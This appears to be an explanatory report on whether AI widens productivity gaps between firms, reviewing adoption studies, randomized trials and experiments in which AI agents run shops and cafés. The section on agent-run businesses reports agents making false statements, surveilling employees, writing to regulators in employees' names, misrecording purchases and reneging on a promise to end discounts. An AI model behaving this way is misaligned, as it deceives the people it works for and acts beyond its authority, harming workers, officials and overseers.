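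Adopters had also spent more on intangible assets. The researchers approximated one of these, organization capital, by adding up each company's past selling, general and administrative costs and writing off 20% of the total each year. A company that has always spent $10,000 per employee a year would have $50,000 of organization capital per employee. Companies with more organization capital in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to adopt it in 2024 and 2025. When the researchers left out technology and research-heavy industries, the association halved and was no longer statistically significant.

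AI can't have caused differences that existed in 2021, so this is evidence of selection. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers counted companies without a ChatGPT Enterprise account as non-adopters, even though they may be using a rival's model.

British data suggest that AI adoption also depends on management. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used a government survey that scored firms' management practices in 2020 and asked about their technology in 2023. Firms with higher scores were significantly more likely to have adopted AI. The scores didn't predict whether a firm adopted robots, specialised equipment or specialised software, so well-managed firms weren't just buying more technology of every kind.

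Practices for monitoring performance, such as tracking targets, best predicted adoption. That makes sense if AI's output needs checking. A bakery that already records how many loaves it throws away each night can tell within weeks whether an AI forecast of demand is any good. Coyle and colleagues matched firms with similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they can't rule out every other explanation.

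*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that had adopted remote work became more likely to adopt generative AI. Its author thinks such sequences of adoption could entrench the gap between leaders and laggards.

All this suggests that AI is reaching the better-run firms first. If AI raises productivity, the gaps between firms should widen for a while. How long they stay wide may depend on how fast good management spreads. Among the Indian weaving mills, good management had hardly spread to neighbouring firms after nine years.

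### Tokens are not productivity

The most dramatic figures are about how much firms use AI. OpenAI measures this in output tokens, the words and fragments of words a model produces. Each month it ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth used 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June.

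OpenAI's "frontier firms" are the top tenth of its users, ranked only by how much AI they use. Like the OECD economists, OpenAI picks its top group afresh each time, so the same firms need not be getting further ahead. An earlier edition, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, gave a ratio of 3.5, up from 2 a year before, but it looked at the 95th percentile and counted tokens per worker, so its figures can't be combined with the newer ones.

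Tokens are an input, so a firm that uses eight times as many tokens per worker as another firm might be producing far more, or it might be wasting most of them.

Much of the recent jump probably comes from firms starting to use agents, which need far more computation than chatbots for long tasks. In the records that Chatterji and colleagues studied, which run to March 2026, ordinary chat still produced the overwhelming majority of tokens. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT tokens of its business customers. If an agent uses 70 times as many tokens per request as a chatbot, a firm that gives a tenth of its requests to agents would use about eight times as many tokens per user as a firm that only chats, even if the agents' work was no better. Handing whole tasks to agents may be very valuable, but token counts don't measure that value.

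Chatterji and colleagues also checked whether heavy use went with high revenue per employee, and found no statistically significant link among adopters. Fortune (2026) presented this as a sign that nobody knows yet whether AI makes companies more money, while noting that the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT. The result therefore can't show whether heavy use raises revenue, but it suggests that among adopters, the firms with the highest revenue per employee did not clearly become the heaviest users.

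Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said in an interview for Capelouto (2026), *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, that heavy token use doesn't necessarily mean productivity and that returns are hard to measure. Chatterji also compared the gap to the one in the early days of the internet, when the first adopters pulled ahead and the rest caught up once the gains were proven.

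### What executives report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives around the end of 2025. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity at their firms by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a further 3.0% gain in 2026.

The economists also asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and staff numbers, which gives a second estimate of the productivity gain. If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.4%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 1.4%. *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary by Baslandze and colleagues, puts the gain calculated this way at about 0.6% for 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026. The economists think executives' direct estimates of productivity gains are higher because better work takes time to bring in revenue.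 Executives may also overestimate a tool they have just paid for, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

The gains were largest in finance and other high-skill services. They were associated more with efforts to develop better products and reach more customers than with cutting costs. Gains from winning customers can widen the gap between firms without raising total output. If the east bakery uses AI to advertise better and takes 50 customers from the west bakery, its revenue per worker rises and the gap widens, but the town eats the same amount of bread.

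In the four countries Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, however, 89% of executives said AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The lower estimate from Baslandze and colleagues, an average gain of 0.6%, fits this result better. It implies that the remaining 11% of firms gained about 5.5% on average, which is plausible. An average gain of 1.8% across all firms would require those firms to have gained about 16%, which is hard to believe. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different firms and periods.

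The two surveys differ more on expected gains. The US executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years, while those in the other survey expected nearly as much in 2026 alone, even on the lower measure. The average across all four countries in the Yotzov survey was 1.4% over three years. Executives gave all these answers between November 2025 and January 2026, before agents produced most of the tokens OpenAI's business customers use, so their expectations may already be out of date.

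Both surveys also provide evidence on which firms benefit. More productive firms were more likely to use AI, and executives at larger and higher-paying firms expected greater gains, according to Yotzov and colleagues. If those executives are right, AI will widen the gaps between firms somewhat.

### Early losses and later gains

A new technology can lower a firm's measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a bakery with ten workers takes two of them off baking for a year to photograph loaves and train a camera to spot burnt ones. It sells 20% less bread with the same staff, so its labour productivity falls by 20%. In later years it sells more than before because it wastes less. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because a graph of productivity dips and then climbs.

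McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found something like it in US factories. They and the Census Bureau collected data on AI use in 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI initially had lower TFP, by 1.33% for each standard deviation on an index of AI use, after they controlled for many other plant features. This happened even though the plants had chosen to adopt AI, and firms usually choose technologies they expect to gain from.

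To deal with selection, McElheran and colleagues used a factor that affected whether a plant adopted AI but shouldn't affect its productivity in any other way: whether a lack of AI expertise had been an obstacle to adoption. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44%, but they don't think a typical adopter lost that much. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on having the expertise, and digitally advanced firms would probably have adopted AI anyway and done better.

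Measurement problems do not fully explain the losses. Plants using AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of a disrupted production line. Older plants did worst, and about half of their TFP loss was associated with dropping structured management practices that had worked before. These practices were part of the plants' organization capital, and they were lost while the new technology was being installed.

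Early adopters that survived grew faster afterwards. Among younger plants, each standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2021. The economists don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts. Comparing only survivors also makes the later results look better than they were, because any plant that AI put out of business is excluded.

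The study covers industrial AI, such as systems that predict demand or inspect parts, not chatbots or agents, but it still bears on the argument about AI-run organizations. A new AI-run firm has no old routines to lose, so it might avoid much of the dip that established firms go through. But the established firms that get through the dip could become harder to beat.

In a second study, *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) follow companies into the period after ChatGPT. They used an AI model to search the earnings calls of 13,331 listed firms worldwide for evidence of actual AI use. Adopters were already larger and faster-growing before they adopted, so they matched each of 1,296 adopters with a similar firm in the same sector that hadn't adopted AI, and compared how the two changed.

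Before the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of matched firms. Afterward, it grew about 1.6 points faster. Plausible values for the second figure range from slightly below zero to about 3.3 points, so the gain is uncertain. Adopters' employment also grew about 0.7 points a year more slowly after ChatGPT came out, so part of any gain came from slower growth in staff.

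This looks like the upswing of a J-curve, but it could also mean that AI got better in late 2022, or that the later figures include different adopters. Matching also can't remove differences that don't appear in the accounts. For example, a new chief executive might reorganize a company and also start talking about AI, and the company's figures would reflect both.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) describes another design, which doesn't rely on a firm's decision to adopt. It sorts firms by the share of their payroll that went to jobs generative AI can do, as measured before November 2022. Suppose 20% of one group adopts AI and 30% of a more exposed group does, and productivity grows 0.5% more in the second group. If exposure matters only through AI use, the extra tenth of firms gained an average of 0.5 / 0.10 = 5%. That assumption is the design's weakness, because office-based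 firms were more exposed to AI and also went through the shift in demand for digital services after the pandemic.

### Know-how that stays and know-how that leaves

Whether a firm's lead lasts depends partly on where its gains come from. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measured firms' AI investment by how many workers with AI skills they employed. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. The economists used job descriptions to identify work that builds organization capital, and traced the gains to AI-skilled jobs that involve such work.

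If they are right, much of the gain from AI comes from what a firm learns while fitting it to its own business. Rivals couldn't get that gain just by renting the same model or copying the software, because they would have to do their own learning. Such gains would widen the gaps between firms and make them last. But successful firms can afford to hire more AI specialists, so the link may partly reflect selection.

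Some of this know-how spreads to other firms when people change jobs. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map where 16,000 US companies had hired their AI workers from. Companies were more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI. This benefit was two to three times as large as that from ordinary information technology.

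However, hiring from firms with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments brought significant gains, while hiring from other firms brought little. Wang and colleagues think that flat, experimental firms produce generalists who know how to make AI work in practice, while a specialist from a rigid firm knows only one part of the job. Companies that are already improving may also find it easier to attract such people, so the researchers checked their results using outside influences on hiring, including differences in how strictly US states enforce noncompete agreements. The results held up.

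Hiring people away from other firms narrows gaps, but it might work less well against an AI-run organization. A rival could hire the generalists from an AI-native firm, but an organization that keeps its know-how in its agents' files and instructions has few people to hire away. Those files could still leak, and the company supplying its model may also learn a good deal.

### AI-native firms

Among firms in ordinary business data, AI-native firms come closest to being run by AI. Kim and Koning studied start-ups from Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young companies, and other US start-ups whose first financing closed between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native start-ups had 25% fewer staff than others in the same industry and cohort. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter. Investors valued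 the two groups about the same.

Equal value with 25% fewer people means about 33% more value per employee (1 / 0.75). But valuations reflect investors' expectations, and investors were very keen on AI in these years. Headcount also leaves out spending on computing, so the figure is weak evidence about TFP. Selection is a problem too, because The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that the startups' hires skewed towards senior people with elite degrees who lived in Silicon Valley. Such a team might have needed fewer people even without AI.

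Fewer managers would be consistent with a lower coordination share. But some of the difference may come from smaller size, because a company of 15 people needs fewer layers of management than one of 20.

Being lean doesn't make a firm take over its industry either. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes research that found generative AI led to more start-ups with fewer workers each, leaving total employment unchanged. Some venture capital firms responded by backing more companies with smaller sums. So far this looks more like many small firms entering, which could help reallocation, than like one firm expanding across a market.

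### Productivity gaps since 2023

The official US series on productivity gaps between firms end too early to test whether AI is changing them, but the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has figures up to 2023. That year, firms at the 90th percentile of labour productivity produced 3.5 times as much per worker as the median firm, compared with an average of 2.9 times before the 2008 financial crisis. The ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles also rose in 2023, as the most productive firms improved and the least productive got worse. The gap between the top and the median has been growing in services and shrinking in manufacturing.

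AI is unlikely to have caused much of this. The gap above the median was wider than before 2008 in a year when few firms used generative AI, and in the US only 3.7% of businesses reported using any AI in September 2023. The British figures also compare firms in very different industries and measure only output per worker, so some of the gap is the difference between, say, a software company and a café.

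Workers weren't moving to better firms any faster, either. According to the ONS, the jobs that firms created and destroyed in 2024 added up to 19.8% of all jobs, down 0.8 percentage points from the year before. If AI had already been helping the best firms take over their markets, this share should have been rising.

The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that labour productivity grew faster between late 2023 and mid-2025 in US industries that used AI more. Differences in AI use accounted for about 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth changed. This comparison has the same selection problem as the others, since industries such as software were growing fast before generative AI.

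The next edition of the British statistics, *Trends in UK business dynamism and productivity* (2026), will extend the series to 2025, but it may still not show much. Suppose AI raised productivity by 1.8% a year at US plants at the 90th percentile and did nothing for those at the 10th. Syverson's ratio of 1.92 would rise to 1.95 after one year and about 2.3 after ten. The one-year change would be easy to miss. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, the average log gap in TFP between plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles fell by 0.040 in 2019 and rose by 0.049 in 2020, each more than twice the 0.018 that AI would add in a year in this example. The Bureau warns that some of these swings may come from plants rotating in and out of its sample.

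## Randomized trials of AI in firms

Randomized trials can isolate the effect of AI because they don't depend on which firms chose to adopt it. For productivity gaps between firms, it matters whether AI brings weak performers closer to strong ones and whether workers' gains show up in the firm's results.

### Passing on the habits of the best agents

In the best known study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large US software company as it introduced an AI assistant. According to Imas's review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, agents with the assistant resolved 14–15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents gained 30–35%. The most skilled gained very little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

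The company gave agents the assistant at different times but did not assign it randomly, so this is slightly weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The data are also old. AI Native Landscape's *Generative AI at Work* dates them to between 2020 and 2022, when models were far less capable than today's.

Novices gained most because the assistant had learned patterns from past conversations, so it could suggest to a new agent what a good one would have said. That reason is probably still relevant. Suppose a novice resolves two problems an hour and an expert resolves three. If the novice improves by a third and the expert doesn't improve, the expert's lead shrinks from 50% to about 12%. The meetings in the earlier call centre experiment also narrowed the gap between agents, but someone had to organize them.

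The company also gained. Faster agents don't increase the number of customer problems, so when they solve 14% more problems per hour, the work takes about 12% fewer hours.

Software also spreads quickly inside a company. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave an AI assistant to some of 5,940 new support agents for four weeks in early 2024. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba made the assistant available to all its agents. The trial covered 15.6% of the agents on its Taobao shopping site, so roughly 38,000 people got access.

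However, workers may not retain the know-how that an AI tool provides. In another study that Imas reviews, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, some of them with an AI assistant. The assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between people with more and less education, but most of the gap came back when they worked without it. A firm that rents such a tool therefore keeps the improvement only until the rental ends.

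AI does not always replace asking a colleague. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) describes a trial of an AI with access to the firm's own knowledge, involving 316 employees in 42 teams. Generalists had larger productivity gains than specialists, but specialists became more sought after for advice.

### When faster work reaches the firm's results

Many trials measure only one part of a job, so their results may not reveal much about a firm's overall productivity. Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding tool completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. But the share of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by about 5.5 percentage points, so it's unclear how much more useful software the companies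 got.

Workers can also misjudge their own gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small, and the slowdown is out of date because today's coding agents are much better. The misjudgement is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask executives how much AI has helped.

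Another trial, of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks the model was good at, those consultants worked 25% faster and raters scored their work 40% higher. On a task beyond the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it, apparently because they trusted its confident wrong answers. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), the trial was formally published in March 2026, three years after the model came out.

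Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured sales, an outcome closer to a firm's results, in experiments with millions of users and products on a large international shopping platform. Imas reports that an AI customer service chatbot raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions by about 2%. Some of the added sales may have come from rival shops, which would help the platform more than the economy.

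The platform got about eight times as much from one use of AI as from another. A company that had tried AI only for product descriptions would have concluded that it was a minor improvement.

### Advice that helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones

When AI gives general business advice, the user has to decide what to do with it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a five-month trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Owners chosen at random could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide.

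The economists could not detect any average effect on revenue or profit. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the half of businesses performing below the median at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

Effects of that size would widen gaps quickly. If the east bakery sells 1,000 loaves a day and the west bakery 800, a 15% gain for the east bakery would take it to 1,150, and a 10% loss for the west bakery would take it to 720. The east bakery's lead would grow from 25% to about 60%.

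Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different suggestions. This probably explains why the result is the opposite of the one in customer support. A support agent gets a suggestion about one problem and usually learns from the customer within minutes whether it worked. A shop owner who asks how to raise sales might be told to advertise, cut prices and stock new products. The owner has to choose among these, and the effect may take weeks to appear and be hard to separate from that of a good or bad season.

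Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in *Generative AI at work* that AI's recommendations may have a different value where the product or the environment changes quickly, and cited the Kenyan trial. Ito quotes the passage.

AI can help weak performers adopt good practice when that means answering a narrow question well. Choosing between plausible plans is also a skill, and the Kenyan assistant did not provide it. A newer model might give better advice or warn owners against bad ideas, but owners would still have to know which facts about their business to tell it.

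### The mapping problem

Even a well-run firm may not know where to use AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, calls this the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process.

Turning faster steps into a faster job is hard partly because a faster step often just delivers work sooner to the next slow one. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* gives the example of a job with ten equally long steps. If AI doubles the speed of one step, the whole job still takes 95% as long as before.

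A firm can gain more by changing several steps together than by speeding up one. Collecting payments from business customers, for example, can take eight steps, with a clerk moving figures between a spreadsheet, an accounting program, a bank's website and email. An AI writing assistant speeds up only the email. The start-up FazeShift had AI do the whole sequence and left people to handle exceptions. Such changes may help only when made together, which was the fourth barrier to diffusion.

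The trial tested whether founders could learn from examples how to find uses for AI. It took place in an online programme that INSEAD, a business school, ran for young companies. The 515 start-ups had a median team size of four, and more than half already had a product and customers. Every start-up received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and partner tools, plus three hours of technical training a week.

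The groups differed in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. According to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, the 260 control start-ups studied standard topics such as how to define their ideal customer, while the 255 treated start-ups studied how AI-native companies had reorganized their work. One of those companies was Gamma, which makes presentation software. Gamma's AI detects how people use the product and generates new versions, so one product manager can do what used to take a team. Gamma also had to add the task of testing whether the AI's versions were better.

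The programme lasted about ten weeks, and only 1.6% of the start-ups dropped out. These were the main results:

| Outcome | Treated start-ups compared with control start-ups |
|---|---|
| Different uses of AI | 8.8 on average, against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launching a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points more likely (18%) |
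| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital founders wanted | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The extra tasks were nearly all internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated founders did not do more selling or meet more investors. They used AI more than the control group did for product development and strategy, and about as much for writing and research.

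In the newsletter *Import AI 452*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) took the trial as a sign that firms that use AI will out-compete firms without it. But the control start-ups also used AI, and had the same tools and technical training. *The Mapping Problem*, a post on the blog thinkingaides, makes this objection and points out that the trial isolated the effect of information about where to use AI. This makes the trial more relevant to productivity gaps, because it shows how firms with the same technology can get different results.

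### How solid the revenue result is

In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered three main outcomes for the trial: the number of uses of AI, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The rise in uses of AI is therefore the firmest result, and the March 2026 paper came too early to include survival.

The abstract of *Mapping AI into Production* gives the revenue ratio without a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. This range can be very wide for start-ups, because most earn little and a few earn a lot. Suppose the control start-ups averaged $1,000 of revenue. A single treated start-up with revenue of about $230,000 would raise the treated average to $1,900, even if the workshops had no effect on the other 254.

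Comparing logged revenue reduces the influence of such outliers, but the range would still be wide. Suppose the logs have a standard deviation of 2, so that a start-up one standard deviation above the typical one earns about seven times as much. With every start-up included, the 95% confidence interval around 1.9 would run from about 1.3 to 2.7. But only about a third of the start-ups had revenue when the programme began, and if the comparison used a third of each group, the interval would run from about 1.0 (no effect) to 3.5. These intervals are illustrative, and the real one depends on how the researchers treated start-ups with no revenue.

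The registered plan was to winsorize financial figures by replacing every value above the 90th or 95th percentile with the value at that percentile. This keeps one lucky start-up from determining the result. But the revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so winsorizing would also remove some of the real effect. Only about 25 start-ups in each group are above the 90th percentile.

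The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. Compounded over 2.7 extra uses, that multiplies revenue by about 1.9, so this is the same result in another form, not further evidence. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses.

The reduction in capital is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but if the p-value is just under 0.05, the 95% interval runs from almost nothing to about $440,000. The figure also describes how much money founders wanted to raise, which may differ from how much they needed. Some treated founders may have copied a workshop example, Ranger, a software-testing company whose founder sold a service first and put off raising money.

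Higher revenue without more staff looks like a gain in labour productivity. The effect on TFP is less clear, because treated start-ups probably used more computing power, and free credits hid at least part of its cost.

Human reviewers checked the uses of AI that founders reported and removed duplicates, which makes that count more reliable. But thinkingaides points out that the trial didn't measure the quality of the work. One start-up, for example, used an AI agent to write plans for clinical trials, where misreading a rule could have serious consequences. Ten weeks is also too short to tell whether the start-ups will keep growing faster or have had a one-time gain.

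### Which start-ups gained

Neither start-ups that were already ahead nor founders with technical backgrounds gained more from the workshops than others did. The effect on winning customers was larger among start-ups that had none yet. This looks more like diffusion to weaker firms than the Kenyan result does.

This is compatible with the finding that revenue gains were largest at the top, because that finding compares the best treated start-ups with the best control start-ups at the end of the programme, and these need not be the ones that led at the start. For example, if ten equally promising bakeries learn a new method and two of them become very successful, the gaps between the ten grow even though none had a head start. Better information about AI could therefore help weak firms catch up and still widen the gaps in an industry.

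The mapping trial also differs from the Indian one, in which a month of diagnosis did little without four months of practical help. In the mapping trial, examples alone changed what founders did. A team of four can reorganize in a weekend, which is harder for a mill with 270 employees and a family dispute. These founders had also joined a programme about AI, so they were probably keen to experiment. Buteau likewise doubts that the same workshops would do as much for a large company with an established hierarchy.

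### Managers who can speed or stall adoption

In larger firms, middle managers often decide how much their teams use a new tool. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 managers in the US and UK. Each watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long. One summarized research showing that AI raises productivity, another covered evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

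Managers who saw a video about job losses were 0.4–0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than the neutral group. About two in three scored below that group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. A video about productivity had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already thought well of AI, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

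These managers also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, so they don't seem to have been protecting their teams the way the Pakistani cutters protected their pay. Merritt and colleagues think the news made managers favour the status quo. Doubts about AI's benefits and worries about its risks explained the fall in support for AI about equally.

The experiment measured intentions right after participants watched a video, in an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than most managers. It doesn't show how many managers would actually block a tool, or for how long. Still, it suggests that a firm can buy AI, train everyone and use it less than its rivals because of what its managers have heard about AI. An AI-run organization would have no human middle managers to persuade, though its owners could react to the same news.

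### Good practice in using AI has to spread too

Alibaba could quickly give thousands of support agents the same assistant because someone had already decided what it was for. The control start-ups in the mapping trial had powerful general tools but had to decide for themselves how to use them, and they found fewer uses than the start-ups that saw how others had done it. Knowing where to use AI is therefore a management practice, and firms can be slow to learn it even when the technology is available to everyone.

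A firm that learns early how to use AI could get ahead of rivals that rent the same models. But the lead might not last, since the treated start-ups learned enough from a series of one-hour workshops to change their work. Such workshops cost far less than the $250,000 a weaving mill would have paid for its consultants, and anyone with good examples could offer them to a whole industry.

However, the examples may go out of date. Best practices "are still emerging", Hyunjin Kim wrote in a post quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*. Buteau expects firms will have to keep searching as models improve. If so, the firms that search best could stay ahead even though every method they find eventually spreads.

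Other trials study more ordinary businesses. One, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs*, tests whether access to tools or help using them gets small and medium-sized firms past the obstacles to adoption. A British trial, registered in Aristidou et al. (2025), *AI Adoption*, runs until the end of December 2026 and will use official company records as well as firms' own reports, so its results should be easier to trust than revenue figures from founders.

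In all the trials with results so far, people decided where to use AI. An AI-run organization would have to work that out for itself.

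## Trials of organizations run by AI agents

Since 2025 AI agents have run a few small shops, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. In other trials, researchers have measured how much extra agents add when teams of up to 1,024 work together on software and reasoning problems. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a large team of agents runs a sizeable business.

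### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent could search the web, chat with customers, keep notes and change prices. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and charged the agent by the hour.

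The shop lost money. One employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

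Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop improved over the rest of the year, with newer Claude models and better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the business was still tiny. At one point its revenue for the quarter was $2,649, against a target of $15,000.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the profit figures can't show which change helped most. Its staff thought one of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. They compared such procedures to institutional memory. The rule is organization capital that is very easy to copy, since it consists of a few lines of instructions.

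Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic put the shopkeeper under a second agent, called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop just as much, and made a subtraction error of about $64 in a message about the $15,000 target. Anthropic attributes the manager's limited success to both agents running on the same underlying model and therefore sharing many weaknesses.

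This is weak evidence against the idea that copies of one AI could replace layers of managers. Human managers often catch mistakes because they know different things from the people they supervise. A third agent, which only designed and sold branded goods, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved purchases. They also had to step in when the agents made a bad deal. For example, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

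Many of the customers were Anthropic staff trying to trick the agents for fun. An ordinary shop would get fewer pranks, but its customers could also go elsewhere more easily.

### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells games, books and household items. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. One was for candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

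Other mistakes could have been more serious. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists false statements about the store, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice dated 13 days after the opening, describes revenue as growing but gives no figure, and neither do press reports from the first weeks.

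The agent makes the daily decisions, but people do everything that requires a body or a legal identity. The founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

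The company's second public business is a café in Stockholm, where human baristas make the coffee and Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages nearly everything else. The café started on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). It took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, or roughly $330 a day to cover rent, ingredients and the baristas' wages. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) puts sales at a little over $5,700 in May and says that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. The agent seemed to be struggling to make a profit.

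Many of Mona's errors came from not knowing the café it was running. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. New café staff make similar mistakes, but they learn a lot by looking around the kitchen.

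Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit through an online service that didn't ask for BankID, Sweden's digital identity system. It attached its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. It also wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS. Agents have no legal identity, so they can deal with officials only where identity isn't checked or by using someone else's name.

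Willison objects that the experiment wastes the time of suppliers and police officers who never agreed to take part. That time also matters for measuring productivity. If a café's supplier has to answer several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to fix one order, the café is using labor that won't appear in its accounts.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that humans probably couldn't do much better than the vending machine agent, and that an agent might be able to run a company like Walmart in about two years. Petersson has an obvious interest in making such claims, but also admitted that simpler operations work better. In a test with about 25 Fortune journalists, Andon Labs' agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline. Petersson said that the agent did well with one task but got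 overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Using more agents might solve that problem, if they can coordinate.

### What more agents add

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the largest published test of whether adding agents helps. Teams of agents had six hours to rebuild five well-known programs from scratch, without internet access. They could run the original programs but couldn't see the code. Hidden tests checked how closely each new version matched the original.

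No agent was in charge. Each one announced on a shared board which part it was taking, wrote the code, merged it into the common version and chose its next job. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Agents | Hidden tests passed, average of five programs | Percentage points gained per doubling of the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | |
| 8 | 20.68% | 0.5 |
| 32 | 26.52% | 2.9 |
| 128 | 28.78% | 1.1 |

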